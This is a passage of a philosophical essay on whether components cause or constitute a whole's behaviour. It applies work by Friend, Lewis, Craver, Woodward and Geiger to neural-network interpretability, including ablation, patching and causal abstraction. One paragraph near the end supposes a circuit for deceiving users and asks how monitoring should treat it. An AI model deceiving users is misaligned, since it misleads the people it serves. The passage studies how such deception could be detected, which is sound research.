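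A worse problem would arise if whatever causes an event had to cause every part of it, because a part that caused its whole would then have to cause itself. Friend rejects this principle, and it does seem too strong, since a speech can cause a riot even if some of the rioters had come to break windows anyway. But Friend also has to reject Lewis's stricter standard for piecemeal causation, which is close to the same principle because it requires every part of the effect to depend on the cause.

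The next idea, from Hume, is that the existence of one thing never implies the existence of another. Applied to causes and effects, it rules out necessary connections, so each must be able to occur without the other. The plates could have failed without the bridge collapsing. Supports under the bridge might have held it up, or someone might have crushed the plates in a vice without ever building a bridge.

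Friend first suggests that it may not matter whether the collapse could have occurred without the plates' failure. He thinks the human species could not have existed without a particular mutation in some distant ancestor, yet the mutation was one of its causes. He also points out that Lewis's theory of counterfactuals needs only half of the ban. The theory has to make sense of situations in which a cause occurs without its effect, but it doesn't require that the effect could have occurred without the cause.

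In any case, Friend thinks the collapse could have occurred without the failure at U10. The bridge had other weak points. The NTSB found that 24 plates, including those at the joints labelled U4 and L11, should have been about twice as thick as they were. If the bridge had given way at L11 that evening, one could reasonably call it the same collapse with a different beginning, as long as one isn't too strict about what counts as the same collapse.

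Friend's argument requires that the collapse could have occurred without the U10 failure but wouldn't have. If it would have occurred anyway, the failure would neither explain the collapse nor give anyone control over it. The bridge seems to satisfy both conditions. The NTSB considered whether the collapse had begun at L11, where the plates were corroded as well as thin, and found from a computer model that those plates could have borne much greater loads than the ones that broke the plates at U10. So a heavier load might have started the collapse at L11, but if the U10 plates had held, the bridge would probably have stayed up that evening.

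Lewis's remaining requirement is that neither event be part of the other, even accidentally. This does exclude the plates' failure. Friend objects that Lewis supports the requirement only with Kim's "Larry" example, which involves an essential part, since nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr". If writing "rr" doesn't cause the writing of "Larry", the ban on necessary connections is enough to explain why, and that ban doesn't apply to a part that the whole could have lacked. On Friend's diagnosis, only essential parts are unable to cause their wholes.

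Friend isn't wholly convinced that essential parts never cause their wholes. He imagines someone who means to write "embarrassed" but, as soon as she has written the two r's, can't help changing the word to "Larry". It might then seem natural to say that writing "rr" caused her to write "Larry".

His example of the human species also raises a problem for the diagnosis. If the species couldn't have existed without the mutation and is nevertheless an effect of it, then a necessary connection of this sort doesn't rule out causation, and something else must be wrong in the "Larry" case. Lewis could say that the problem is causal dependence between events that have something in common, not simply a necessary connection. In *Events*, he considers the possibility that Socrates's death was essentially the death of Socrates, and that Socrates was essentially the product of a particular conception.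 The death could not then have occurred without the conception, but Lewis accepts this dependence as causal because the two events happened in regions that don't overlap. His objection therefore applies to accidental parts as well as essential ones, since both have as much in common with their wholes.

### Looking for a better test than "Larry"

Direct replies to Friend are hard to find. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists six works that cite *Can parts cause their wholes?*, but none of them seems to be a direct reply. Hoffmann-Kolss's *Interventionism and Non-Causal Dependence Relations* (2022) starts from the premise that causes must be distinct from their effects. Her example is that a room's being at 15°F doesn't cause it to be below freezing. Friend could agree. A room can't be at 15°F without being below freezing, and even the half of Hume's ban that Friend accepts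 rules out causes that couldn't have occurred without their effects.

Swain (1980), in *Causation and Distinct Events*, argued that "distinct" should mean more than "not identical", because a broader notion deals with a range of troublesome cases, several of them Kim's. That gives some support to a requirement like Lewis's. But if all the troublesome cases involve necessary connections, Friend's weaker requirement deals with them equally well. To decide between the two requirements, we need a case where the whole depends on an accidental part that doesn't seem to cause it.

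A small change to an example from Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, may provide a case of a part causing its whole. Blanchard describes a court that can convict only if all three of its judges vote to do so, and he takes the verdict to depend on each vote, but not causally. (He is asking a different question, whether the court as a whole causes what one judge's vote causes.) In the changed version, two votes are enough, and the first two judges vote to convict while the third votes to acquit. The first judge's vote is only an accidental part of the conviction, because a different pair could have produced it. But there would have been no conviction without her vote, so by Friend's diagnosis it can be a cause of the verdict.

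Anyone who agrees with Blanchard about the unanimous court will find it odd that relaxing the voting rule could turn a noncausal dependence into a causal one. Friend could reply that the votes cause the verdict under both rules, since they explain it and make the judges responsible for it. That may well be right, but Friend would then have to give up the idea that only accidental parts can be causes.

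### The rest of the collapse

The best reply to Friend is probably that the plates' failure caused only the *rest* of the collapse. An anonymous referee compared the case to a line of dominoes in which the first topples by itself and each one knocks over the next. Friend says he doesn't know whether the first domino's fall caused the whole line to fall or only the others. But he thinks it is far from nonsensical to say it caused the whole line to fall, and that someone could deny this and still accept that the bridge's collapse was caused by one of its parts.

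Friend's objection to talking about the rest of the collapse instead is that the collapse of the bridge is a clear and familiar event, whereas the collapse of everything except the U10 plates is artificial. But one doesn't have to subtract the plates. Their failure was an early stage of the collapse, and the centre span's fall into the river was a later stage that is just as familiar as the whole. (The plates fell too, but their falling was a different event from their failing.) The NTSB divides the collapse in much this way. It calls the plates' failure the "initiating event" and says that this put unsupportable loads on the remainder of the structure. It gives the probable cause of the whole collapse as the plates' inadequate capacity, which had been there since the bridge was built.

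Rewording the claim is less convenient when the part lasts as long as the whole. If a drummer keeps a band together from the first bar of a song to the last, every later stage of the performance includes drumming. One would have to say that the drumming affected what the *others* played, and their playing alone is a slightly artificial event, though not a mysterious one.

All three of Friend's marks seem to apply even if the effect is only the span's fall rather than the whole collapse. The plates' failure explains why the span fell, whoever was responsible for the failure was responsible for the fall, and preventing the failure would have prevented the fall. It is also still natural to say "the plates' failure caused the collapse", but that is weak evidence for Friend, because Lewis's looser standard for piecemeal causation allows it too. Friend is right that Lewis's rule needs more defence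 than Lewis gave it, but the bridge isn't a clear counterexample.

### Answering "yes" and computing 2x + x

Friend doesn't discuss neural networks, but his distinction between essential and accidental parts can be applied to the small network. Suppose that, in the run with x = 1, the whole is *the network's answering "yes"*, meaning the entire process and not only the output. The network could have answered "yes" with A at 1 instead of 2, because Y would have been 2. It could even have done so with A at zero, if B had been 2. So A's having the value 2 is an accidental part of the process. But B was in fact 1, and with B at 1, ablating A to zero gives "no". As with Friend's bridge, the whole could have occurred without the part, but it wouldn't have.

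Friend's view therefore allows A to be a cause of the whole process, whereas Lewis's doesn't. B is also an accidental part, but the network would have answered "yes" without it, so Friend's three marks give no similar reason to call B a cause.

Now suppose that the whole is *the network's computing 2x + x*. Working out 2x is an essential part of that. A network that multiplied x by 3 in a single step would give the same answers, but it wouldn't be computing 2x + x. Ablating A prevents this computation, just as leaving out "rr" prevents anyone from writing "Larry". If the ban on necessary connections rules out causation in the "Larry" case, it rules it out here too.

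Claims about circuits can take either form. The description "the model completes the repeated pattern" doesn't specify how the model does it, so any particular attention head is an accidental part of what happens. The description "the model completes the pattern by using these two heads" makes both heads essential. On Friend's diagnosis, the heads might cause the behaviour under the first description but not the second, even if both descriptions are true of the same run.

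Whichever description one chooses, one can still say that A caused only what came later, the sum and the answer. Friend would add that A caused the whole process, including the step in which B took the value 1, although it didn't cause that step individually. Ablating A gives "no" whether or not Friend is right, so the experiment can't settle the question.

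## The view that components constitute the behaviour and do not cause it

If Lewis is right that a part never causes its whole, wholes must depend on their parts in some other way. Philosophers who study explanation in biology call this dependence constitution. On this view, when a worm backs away from a touch on the head, the firing of some of its neurons is one of the activities that make up the behaviour. The neurons matter to the behaviour because they take part in it, and they needn't also cause it.

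Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, developed this view in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A biologist can explain a worm's response by describing what led to it, such as its evolution, or what it consists of, such as the activity of neurons and muscles during the response. Craver wanted to know how scientists tell which parts belong in the second kind of explanation. He and his critics take their examples mostly from biology, so applying their ideas to neural networks extends what they wrote.

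### Causation within a level

In this literature, a mechanism is a collection of things whose organised activities are responsible for some behaviour. *Top-down causation without top-down causes* (Craver and Bechtel, 2007) uses mechanisms to define levels. One thing is at a lower level than another if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. The retina is at a lower level than the eye because it helps the eye turn light into nerve signals, and the light-sensitive cells in the retina are at a lower level still.

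A small thing that affects a larger one isn't necessarily a component of it. A virus that kills a general isn't a component of her, so this is ordinary causation between a small thing and a large one. A fatal heart attack is different, because the heart is a component in the general's circulation. When it stops, her other tissues no longer receive oxygen, and they stop working. Craver and Bechtel accept all of this as causation, but they deny that the failure of her tissues then causes her death, because her death consists of that failure.

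Craver and Bechtel treat apparent causation from whole to part in the same way. When Hal starts a game of tennis, his muscle cells start to use more glucose, and it is natural to say that the tennis caused this. Nerve signals made his muscles contract, the contractions used up the cells' chemical fuel, and this set off the reactions that break down glucose. In each step, one component affects another. The nerve signals are also part of Hal's playing tennis. Craver and Bechtel call the result a mechanistically mediated effect, which combines causation within a level with constitution between levels.

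One reason not to call the tennis and the glucose cause and effect is Lewis's requirement that causes and effects be distinct. Another is that causation usually runs one way. The sun's height determines the length of a shadow, for example, and not the reverse. But a mechanism and its components each change when the other does. Craver and Bechtel admit that these arguments aren't decisive, and that someone could stretch the word "cause" to cover the relation between part and whole. They see no need to, since "component" already describes it.

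They also cite a warning from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. The *Betty Crocker Cookbook* correctly explained that microwaves speed up the molecules in food, but then added that the molecules heat the food by rubbing against each other. The heat just is the molecules' motion, so the motion can't also produce it.

On this approach, in the run with x = 1, A's value of 2 is a cause of the sum being 3, and both are parts of the process of answering "yes". "A caused the network to answer 'yes'" would then be shorthand for a causal claim about A and the sum and a claim about what the answering consists of. Craver and Bechtel don't mind such shorthand as long as nobody takes it to describe an extra causal relation.

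### Testing for mutual manipulability

Most of a worm's parts have nothing to do with how it backs away from a touch, so researchers need a way to find the ones that do. Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. As Craver and colleagues restate it, three conditions are together enough to show that a component is constitutively relevant to a behaviour.

1. The component is part of the system.
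2. Some change to the component's activity changes the system's behaviour.
3. Some change to the system's behaviour changes the component's activity.

A biologist can disable a neuron in a worm and see whether the worm still backs away, then tap another worm's head and see whether the same neuron fires.

In a network, ablation and patching test condition 2. To test condition 3, a researcher gives the network a different input or task and records what the component does. Component A meets both conditions. Ablating it changes the answer from "yes" to "no", and changing x from 1 to 0 changes the answer to "no" and A's value from 2 to 0. B also meets both conditions. Ablating it when x = 1 leaves the answer at "yes", but condition 2 requires only that *some* change to B alter the behaviour, and patching in B's value from x = −2 does so.

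The two halves of the test guard against different mistakes. Suppose the network also calculated C = 5x but never used the result. C would rise and fall with the input, and anyone who recorded it could work out the answer, but overwriting it would not affect the output. Ablation can therefore distinguish C from A, while recording their activity can't. The opposite mistake is to count something as a component when the behaviour merely requires it, such as the heartbeat a person needs to complete a word. Ablation alone can't rule this out, so Craver and Bechtel describe the loss of a behaviour after damage to a part as only prima facie evidence that the part is a component.

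The test is less clear about a component that fails only half of it, as C does. Craver's explicit rule is that a part is irrelevant if it fails both halves, and he and his later co-authors say that passing only one leaves the question open. But Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that his book doesn't always follow this rule. Blood flow in the brain increases during mental tasks, and Craver excludes it from the mechanism because preventing the increase wouldn't stop anyone from doing the task. By that reasoning, C is irrelevant too. Interpretability researchers reason the same way when they drop an attention head from a circuit because ablating it had no effect, and Craver's explicit rule isn't enough to justify this.

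### Why nobody can intervene on the whole alone

The main objection to the test concerns condition 3. Craver took his notion of an intervention from Woodward, who requires that an intervention on one variable, made to test its effect on another, affect the second only through the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that nobody can intervene on a whole system's behaviour in this way to test its effect on a component.

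1. A system's behaviour can't change unless the activity of at least one component changes.
2. So whatever a researcher does to change the behaviour must also change a component.
3. If the change reaches the component through the behaviour, then a whole has affected its part. If it reaches the behaviour through the component, then a part has affected its whole. Craver's view rules out both kinds of causation.
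4. So the researcher's action must change the behaviour and the component by separate routes, as a common cause of both.
5. A common cause of two things isn't a proper intervention on one of them, so condition 3 asks for something impossible.

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it changes other relevant things besides its target. Testing a sleeping pill by giving it with whisky is fat-handed, and giving it with water instead avoids the problem. A behaviour and its components can't be separated in this way. Changing x from 1 to 3 makes the small network calculate 6 + 3 instead of 2 + 1. The new input changes A, and A's new value is part of what makes the calculation different, so the calculation didn't change first and then alter A.

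Nobody doubts that tapping a worm's head and recording its neurons is informative. The objection matters because, if the test relies on a theory of causation, passing it seems to show that the relation is causal. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel describes this as a dilemma: either constitutive relevance is a kind of causation, or proper interventions on the whole are impossible. Bert Leuridan accepts that it is a kind of causation that runs in both directions, but most philosophers of mechanisms don't want to follow him.

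Baumgartner and Gebharter keep constitution separate from causation by changing the theory of interventions. They start from a later version of Woodward's account, which lets an intervention also change things on which its target depends noncausally. Since that version would again make components and wholes causes of each other, they add the requirement that a cause must change before its effect. But with this requirement, mutual manipulability between the component and the behaviour is no longer evidence of constitution. So they turn the objection into a further test. If every intervention on the behaviour is also a direct intervention on one of its components, constitution is the best explanation of why the two always change together.

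Felipe Romero's version, as Krickel reports it, also requires every intervention on a component to change the behaviour. That seems too strict for networks. If the behaviour is answering "yes", ablating B when x = 1 doesn't change the behaviour, so B wouldn't count as a component. Baumgartner and Gebharter's version allows this case, because a part can change without changing the whole, although the whole can't change unless at least one part does.

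### Components between an input and an output

Craver, with Glennan and Povich, responded by denying that scientists ever intervene on the whole. On their revised view, a behaviour is a process that begins with an input and ends with an output. In the worm's response, the input is a tap on the head and the output is backward movement. Someone who taps the worm intervenes on the input, which causes a neuron to fire, and the firing helps to cause the movement. Each step is ordinary causation between an earlier stage and a later one.

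Craver and colleagues replace the old test with three experiments, which have close counterparts in interpretability.

| Experiment | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the component | Disable the neuron and tap the head. The worm's movement changes or doesn't happen. | Give the input and ablate the component. The output changes. |
| Stimulate the component | Drive the neuron with an electric current. The worm backs away. | Patch the component's activation into a run on another input. The output appears. |
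| Activate the whole process | Tap the head. The neuron fires as the worm backs away. | Give the input and record the component as the output appears. |

They add a matching condition, which requires the activity that the researcher inhibits or stimulates to be of the same kind as the activity the input normally produces, and in an overlapping range. Brushing a worm's head makes a neuron fire faster, and stimulating that neuron hard enough can kill the neuron, but it doesn't follow that brushing kills neurons by making them fire. A researcher might get a striking output by multiplying an attention head's activation by fifty, without learning much about what the head does at its usual strength. Patching in an activation from a real input is less likely to break the condition, though it can still produce combinations of activations that no single input would.

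Component A passes easily. When x = 0, both components are 0 and the answer is "no". Patching in A's value from x = 1 makes the sum 2, which gives a "yes". B is harder to judge. When x = 0.8, A is 1.6 and B is 0.8, so the answer is "yes", and ablating B turns it into "no". But patching that 0.8 into the run with x = 0 leaves the answer at "no", because B must be at least 2 to produce a "yes" there. B reaches 2 only on larger inputs, where ablating it doesn't change the answer. Craver and colleagues admit that their matching condition is vague, and this matters for B because whether it passes depends on how wide the researcher makes the range.

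They also say that passing is sufficient for being a component but not necessary. Removing one kidney may have no measurable effect on a person's blood, because the other does the work of both, but the missing kidney was still a component. And nobody can make a bicycle go by stimulating the bracket that holds its pedal axle in place, though the bicycle won't go without it.

According to Craver and colleagues, these experiments work because being constitutively relevant is the same thing as lying causally between the input and the output. They build on Harinen (2014), who concluded in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* that many relations between levels are causal, but they do not accept that conclusion. In their view, the tap causes the neuron to fire and the firing helps cause the worm's movement, but the firing is a part of the whole process from tap to movement, not a cause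 of it.

Baumgartner and Casini think this gives up what made Craver's original account distinctive. If finding the components means finding the causes between an input and an output, a constitutive explanation is just a detailed causal explanation. A new input also doesn't change the behaviour, because on the revised view the behaviour is the relation between inputs and outputs. Changing that relation would require rewiring the worm's brain or, in the small network, changing the weights.

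They also show that a component can pass all three experiments, and the matching condition, without carrying an influence from input to output. Their example is abstract, but a similar one in a language model could be an attention head that responds to a prompt's topic only when the prompt is in French, and affects the answer only when the prompt is in English. Recordings from French prompts would show the head responding to the topic, and ablation and patching on English prompts would show it affecting the answer. But the topic would not influence the answer through this head in either language.

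A researcher who averages over prompts in both languages could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background conditions fixed, blocking the other routes from input to output, and checking whether a change in the input still affects the output. Interpretability researchers can do something similar with path patching.

### Coupling that no experiment can break

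Baumgartner and Casini prefer No De-Coupling, a theory they first proposed in 2017. Nobody can change a whole without changing at least one of its components. This fact caused trouble for Craver, but No De-Coupling uses it to define constitution. On this definition, a component constitutes a behaviour if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions.

- Whenever the activities in the set occur, they occur as part of the behaviour in space and time.
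- Everything that causes a change in the behaviour also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- The set has no spare members, so taking any of them out would break this link.
- The link survives however many other causes of the behaviour researchers discover.

Researchers gather evidence for the last condition by trying to refute it. They look for new ways of changing the behaviour that leave every member of the set unchanged. If a long and serious search finds none, constitution is the best explanation. If it finds one, that set fails, although its members might belong to another set that passes. Both kidneys count as components on this theory, because each belongs to some set that meets the conditions. The bicycle's bracket doesn't count if it stays the same whatever the rider does.

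A network's weights resemble the bracket, since they don't change with the input. Craver and colleagues can count the weights as components even though their experiments won't detect them. Baumgartner and Casini would presumably treat them as conditions under which the network operates.

Their theory also gives different results depending on whether a network's behaviour means its answer or its entire calculation. Overwriting Y with 0 changes the answer to "no" but leaves A at 2 and B at 1. Since the answer can change while both components stay the same, A and B don't constitute it on this definition. But the entire calculation can't change unless at least one of A, B and Y does. As a set, they therefore have the required link to the calculation, though the theory also requires that each of them be needed. Constitution therefore looks more plausible as an account of how components relate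 to the calculation than of how they relate to the answer.

### Causing a later stage of the whole

In *Making Sense of Interlevel Causation in Mechanisms from a Metaphysical Perspective*, Krickel uses the distinction between a whole and its stages to defend causation between levels. Krickel agrees that a component's activity can't cause the whole behaviour it belongs to. But an activity has two kinds of parts. If a woman goes for a walk while her stomach is digesting, the digestion is a *spatial* part of the walk, because it involves a smaller thing inside her and happens while she is walking. Her turning into the park is a *temporal* part, because it involves all of her for some of the time.

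Components are spatial parts of a behaviour. A component's activity can end before a later stage of the behaviour begins. Neither is then part of the other, so Lewis's rule doesn't prevent the activity from causing that stage. Krickel applies this to the general, whose heart attack can't cause the whole process of her dying if it is part of that process from the start. But if her death is the final stage of the process, the heart attack can literally cause it. Causation from whole to part works the same way, with an earlier stage of the whole affecting a component later on.

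This counts as causation between *levels* only if the later stage is at a higher level than the component. Krickel therefore changes Craver's definition so that a component is at a lower level than each stage of the behaviour, as well as the whole behaviour. One of her reasons is that a behaviour is just its stages in order. When a mouse swims through a maze, for example, it would be odd if its hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, were at a lower level than the whole swim but not than the final turn.

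That isn't conclusive, since what is true of a whole needn't be true of each stage. A play can be longer than a lecture even if none of its scenes is. Her better reason is that, without the change, only things that happen at the same time could be at different levels. A neuron that fired early in the swim wouldn't be at a lower level than anything the mouse did later.

Krickel's other paper uses the same idea to defend mutual manipulability. To satisfy Craver's condition 3, a researcher changes an early stage of the behaviour and sees the component change afterwards. To satisfy condition 2, the researcher changes the component and sees a later stage change. Both relations are causal, but the component's constitutive relevance to the whole behaviour is not. On this reading, a researcher who ablates a head in layer 5 may show that its activity causes what the network as a whole does during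 layer 40, even if the activity only helps to constitute the complete run.

This is close to the best reply to Friend, which is that the plates' failure caused the rest of the bridge's collapse. Craver and Bechtel could accept nearly all of it. They would say that the head affected the components of the later stage, whereas Krickel thinks the claim about the whole network is true without being restated in terms of components.

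### If a circuit constitutes a behaviour

Craver and his co-authors define every mechanism by what it does. A worm has mechanisms for turning, feeding and so on, but no mechanism of the worm as a whole. Likewise, a network has circuits only relative to particular behaviours. The constitution view therefore gives a reason to agree with Williams and colleagues that the best way to divide a network depends on the researcher's goal. The same head can be a component in several circuits, so losing one behaviour after ablating it doesn't show that the head contributes to nothing else.

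The constitution view wouldn't change the result of any ablation. Switching off a circuit would still stop the behaviour, so researchers could control it as before. The most direct change would be to the evidence they need before calling something a component. They would have to pair an ablation with a recording that shows the component responding to the task, preferably on the same prompts and at similar activations. Baumgartner and Casini would also have them search for ways to change the behaviour that bypass the proposed components.

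Whether components constitute behaviour or cause it would also matter for monitoring. Suppose that researchers find a circuit for deceiving the user. If the circuit causes the deception, something later in the network might still prevent it, so the circuit's activity is a warning sign. If the circuit's activity *is* the deceiving, then the deception is already under way, and treating the two as separate influences on the user would count the same thing twice. Which description fits depends partly on what counts as deception. A misleading sentence is an output, and later layers could still change it, whereas planning to mislead someone might consist of the circuit's activity.

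The constitution view sets a higher standard of completeness than the causal view. A list of three causes of a fire can be correct even if the fire had thirty. But according to Baumgartner and Casini, Craver holds that a good constitutive explanation describes all the relevant components and nothing else. Most circuits account for only part of a behaviour. Such a circuit may include several of the behaviour's real causes, but it is probably an incomplete account of what the behaviour consists of.

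## The view that causal claims need only well-defined variables and interventions

Craver took his notion of an intervention from Woodward, whose own theory of causation starts from variables and ways of changing them. It requires less than the other views do, since it doesn't need a theory of events or a division of parts into essential and accidental ones. Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, says that X causes Y when some possible intervention changes X and Y changes with it in a regular way. The change is regular if, within some range of background conditions, setting X to the same value always leads to the same value of Y, or at least to the same probabilities for Y's values.

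A variable is anything that can take more than one value, such as a mass, a voltage or whether a bridge is standing. Activations in a neural network are variables too, and researchers can measure and change every one of them with perfect precision. In *Causal Abstraction*, Atticus Geiger and colleagues contrast this with the weather, brains and economies, where researchers can't do the same for every small variable.

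### What counts as an intervention

Some ways of changing X are useless for finding out whether X causes Y. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward gives four conditions that a variable I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y.

1. I causes X.
2. I takes over control of X, so that X stops responding to its usual causes.
3. If I affects Y, it does so only through X.
4. I isn't correlated with any cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

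In the small network, overwriting A with zero meets all four conditions. It sets A, cuts A off from x, and affects Y only through A. Changing x from 1 to 0 also makes A zero, but it isn't an intervention on A with respect to Y, because it also changes B, which breaks condition 3. A researcher could break condition 4 by ablating A only on small inputs. Y would be low on those runs partly because B was low, so a researcher who compared them with ordinary runs on larger inputs would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the ablation.

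### Variables that nobody can set separately

On Woodward's theory, only variables can be causes or effects. A cell membrane and its ion channels are things, so strictly speaking neither can cause the other. But the voltage across the membrane and the behaviour of a channel are variables, and Woodward says that the voltage affects how the channels behave. He therefore accepts that a feature of a whole can affect a feature of one of its parts. He finds the idea of a whole causing its parts incoherent, because it is typically things that have parts, and things can't be causes.

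The position of a wheel and the position of one of its spokes are both variables, and anyone who turns the wheel changes both. By the definition above, the wheel's position therefore looks like a cause of the spoke's. Woodward blocks this result with a further requirement, which he calls independent fixability. It must be possible to set the variables in a causal model to any combination of the values they could each have on their own, using a separate intervention for each variable. A model fails this requirement if logic, a definition or the relation of part to whole rules out some combination, but not if a combination is only difficult to produce in practice. Nobody can turn a rigid wheel to one position and leave its spoke in another, so a causal model may include either position but not both.

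The same goes for a run of the small network and its components. Let R be a variable that records the whole run, so that with x = 1 its value is "A is 2, B is 1, Y is 3". Nobody can set A to 0 while giving R that value, so A and R can't appear in the same model. Lewis would say that the run doesn't causally depend on A, whereas an interventionist has no legitimate model in which to ask whether it does.

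A, B and Y can appear together because overwriting all three could produce A = 2, B = 1 and Y = 0. The sum is wrong, but the machine can be in that state. If "Y" were only a name for whatever A and B add up to, this combination would be impossible and Y would have to be left out.

The requirement rules out Kim's example but not necessarily Friend's. Nobody can prevent Kim from writing "rr" while making him write "Larry", so those two variables don't belong in one model. With the bridge, all four combinations are possible if Friend is right that the plates' failure and the collapse could each have happened without the other. Independent fixability alone therefore allows his conclusion, though Woodward may reject it because he also requires causes and effects to be distinct in the right way. The result also depends on how finely one describes the whole, as it did for Lewis's fragile events.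 If the variable for the collapse recorded what happened to every plate, it would fail the test just as R does.

### What an experiment should hold fixed

Some critics think Woodward's own definitions imply the conclusion of Kim's exclusion argument, that higher-level properties cause nothing. Their reasoning applies to A as follows.

1. To find out whether A directly affects the answer, one should change A while holding the answer's other causes fixed.
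2. The voltages on the chip that runs the network are also causes of the answer.
3. Nobody can change A from 2 to 0 and leave all the voltages as they were.
4. So nobody can carry out the test, and A doesn't count as a cause.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments are mistaken about what to hold fixed. A drug trial should hold diet fixed because patients can change their diet without taking the drug, and diet might be why they recover. The voltages are what A's having the value 2 amounts to on that machine, so they aren't a rival to A in the way that diet is a rival to the drug. Woodward therefore allows an intervention on a higher-level variable to change whatever that variable depends on noncausally, and he concludes that a property can be a cause without being identical to the physical property that realises it.

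Woodward restricts which higher-level variables can count as causes. A gas can have the same temperature with its molecules in many different arrangements. For the temperature to cause something, Woodward requires all or almost all of those arrangements to have the same effect on it. If some patterns of voltage that counted as "A is 2" led to "yes" and others led to "no", setting A to 2 would be ambiguous, and A wouldn't be a cause of the answer. Engineers build computers so that this doesn't happen.

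Philosophers still disagree about this reply. *Exclusion Excluded* describes a debate over whether interventionists are entitled to reject Kim's principle. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) present what they regard as the strongest interventionist version of the exclusion argument and propose a new way to avoid its conclusion.

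Another objection, which matters more for neural networks, concerns the choice of variables. Interventionists have claimed that their theory explains why high-level explanations, like those in biology or economics, are sometimes better than detailed physical ones. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that it can't, because it puts no effective constraints on the choice of variables. Depending on which variables are allowed, the theory either fails to rank high-level explanations above low-level ones or favors explanations that are too abstract. A theory on which causal claims need only well-defined variables should therefore include a criterion for which variables those are.

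### Matching a network to a simpler model

*Causal Abstraction* offers a precise account of how one set of variables can stand in for another. Geiger and colleagues think that researchers already know, in one sense, every causal fact about a network, because they have all the weights and can calculate every activation, but that they lack a description people can understand. The theory defines when a simple algorithm accurately describes a complicated network, and it has four ingredients.

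- A *low-level model* $\mathcal{L}$, which contains the network's activations and the rule for computing each one.
- A *high-level model* $\mathcal{H}$, which contains a few variables with intelligible meanings and the rules connecting them.
- A map $\tau$, which translates a complete setting of the low-level variables into a complete setting of the high-level ones.
- A map $\omega$, which translates interventions on $\mathcal{L}$ into interventions on $\mathcal{H}$.

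Usually both maps come from an *alignment*, which gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level ones. Groups can't overlap, and the alignment ignores any low-level variables left over. An alignment therefore leaves out some variables, merges others into groups, and merges values that make no difference. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the last operation with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A good model of the bird uses one value for all shades of red.

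Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the network under intervention $i$, and let "Solve" stand for working out the value of every variable. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that $\omega$ translates,

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then works out its effect in the simple model. The two results must match.

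The small network shows why this is a stronger test than comparing ordinary outputs. Suppose one researcher thinks the network doubles x and then adds x, while another thinks it copies x and then triples the copy. Both procedures give 3x, so they can't be distinguished by their outputs on ordinary inputs. The first researcher aligns A with the doubled value, and the second aligns A with the copy, so that an A of 6 translates into a copy of 3. They then patch A from the run with x = 3 into the run with x = 1.

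| Run | Double x, then add x | Copy x, then triple it | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x = 1, with A from x = 3 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

The network gives 7, so the doubling model passes and the tripling model fails. In the tripling model, x affects the output only through the copy, but in the network x also affects the output through B, bypassing A.

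The experiment refutes the copy-and-triple model only under the alignment with A. A and B can also be described by their sum and difference, a change of axes that loses no information. With x = 1, the sum is 3 and the difference is 1. With x = 3, the sum is 9. Patching only the sum into the run with x = 1 keeps the difference at 1, so A becomes 5, B becomes 4 and Y becomes 9. The tripling model predicts this result if the copy is one third of the sum, and its predictions hold for any pair of inputs. The success is slightly trivial, because A + B is what the network is about to compute. But it meets the condition, so the same network implements both algorithms, each relative to its own choice of variables.

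Neither high-level model has to include A. The doubled value and A belong to different models, and the map between them isn't a causal relation. A defender of the constitution view could accept this much. This separation also means that nobody needs to ask whether the doubled value competes with A to cause the answer, much as Woodward saw no competition between A and the voltages.

### Scoring a partial match

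Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers need a score. The usual one is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of patches on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. In symbols, with patches $i$ drawn from some chosen distribution,

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{output of } \mathcal{L}_i = \text{output of } \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big]\Big]$$

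where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If every patch copies an activation from a run on the same input, nothing changes and the score is just ordinary accuracy.

If x can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 in the small network, patching A from every input into every input, including itself, gives 16 patches. The doubling model scores 100%. The tripling model, with its copy aligned with A, is right only when both inputs are the same, so it scores 4 out of 16, or 25%. If the output is "yes" or "no" instead of the value of Y, the tripling model's score rises to 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. It is then wrong only when A is patched from x = 0 into x = 2 or x = 3. A high score may therefore mean only that the output is too coarse to show the model's mistakes.

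Geiger and colleagues' main example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers built a network by hand to work this way, aligning four neurons with the check on one pair and four with the check on the other. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs. There are 81², or 6,561, ways to choose an input and one source for a patch, and 81³, or 531,441, ways if each check takes its value from its own source. The network and the algorithm matched in every case.

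When researchers train a network on this task, they cannot tell from its weights whether it uses the algorithm, and the checks need not correspond to individual neurons. *Distributed alignment search* addresses this by learning a change of axes, like the switch from A and B to their sum and difference, and searching for directions in activation space that behave like the algorithm's variables under patching. It finds such directions for hierarchical equality.

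### Ablation as a three-variable model

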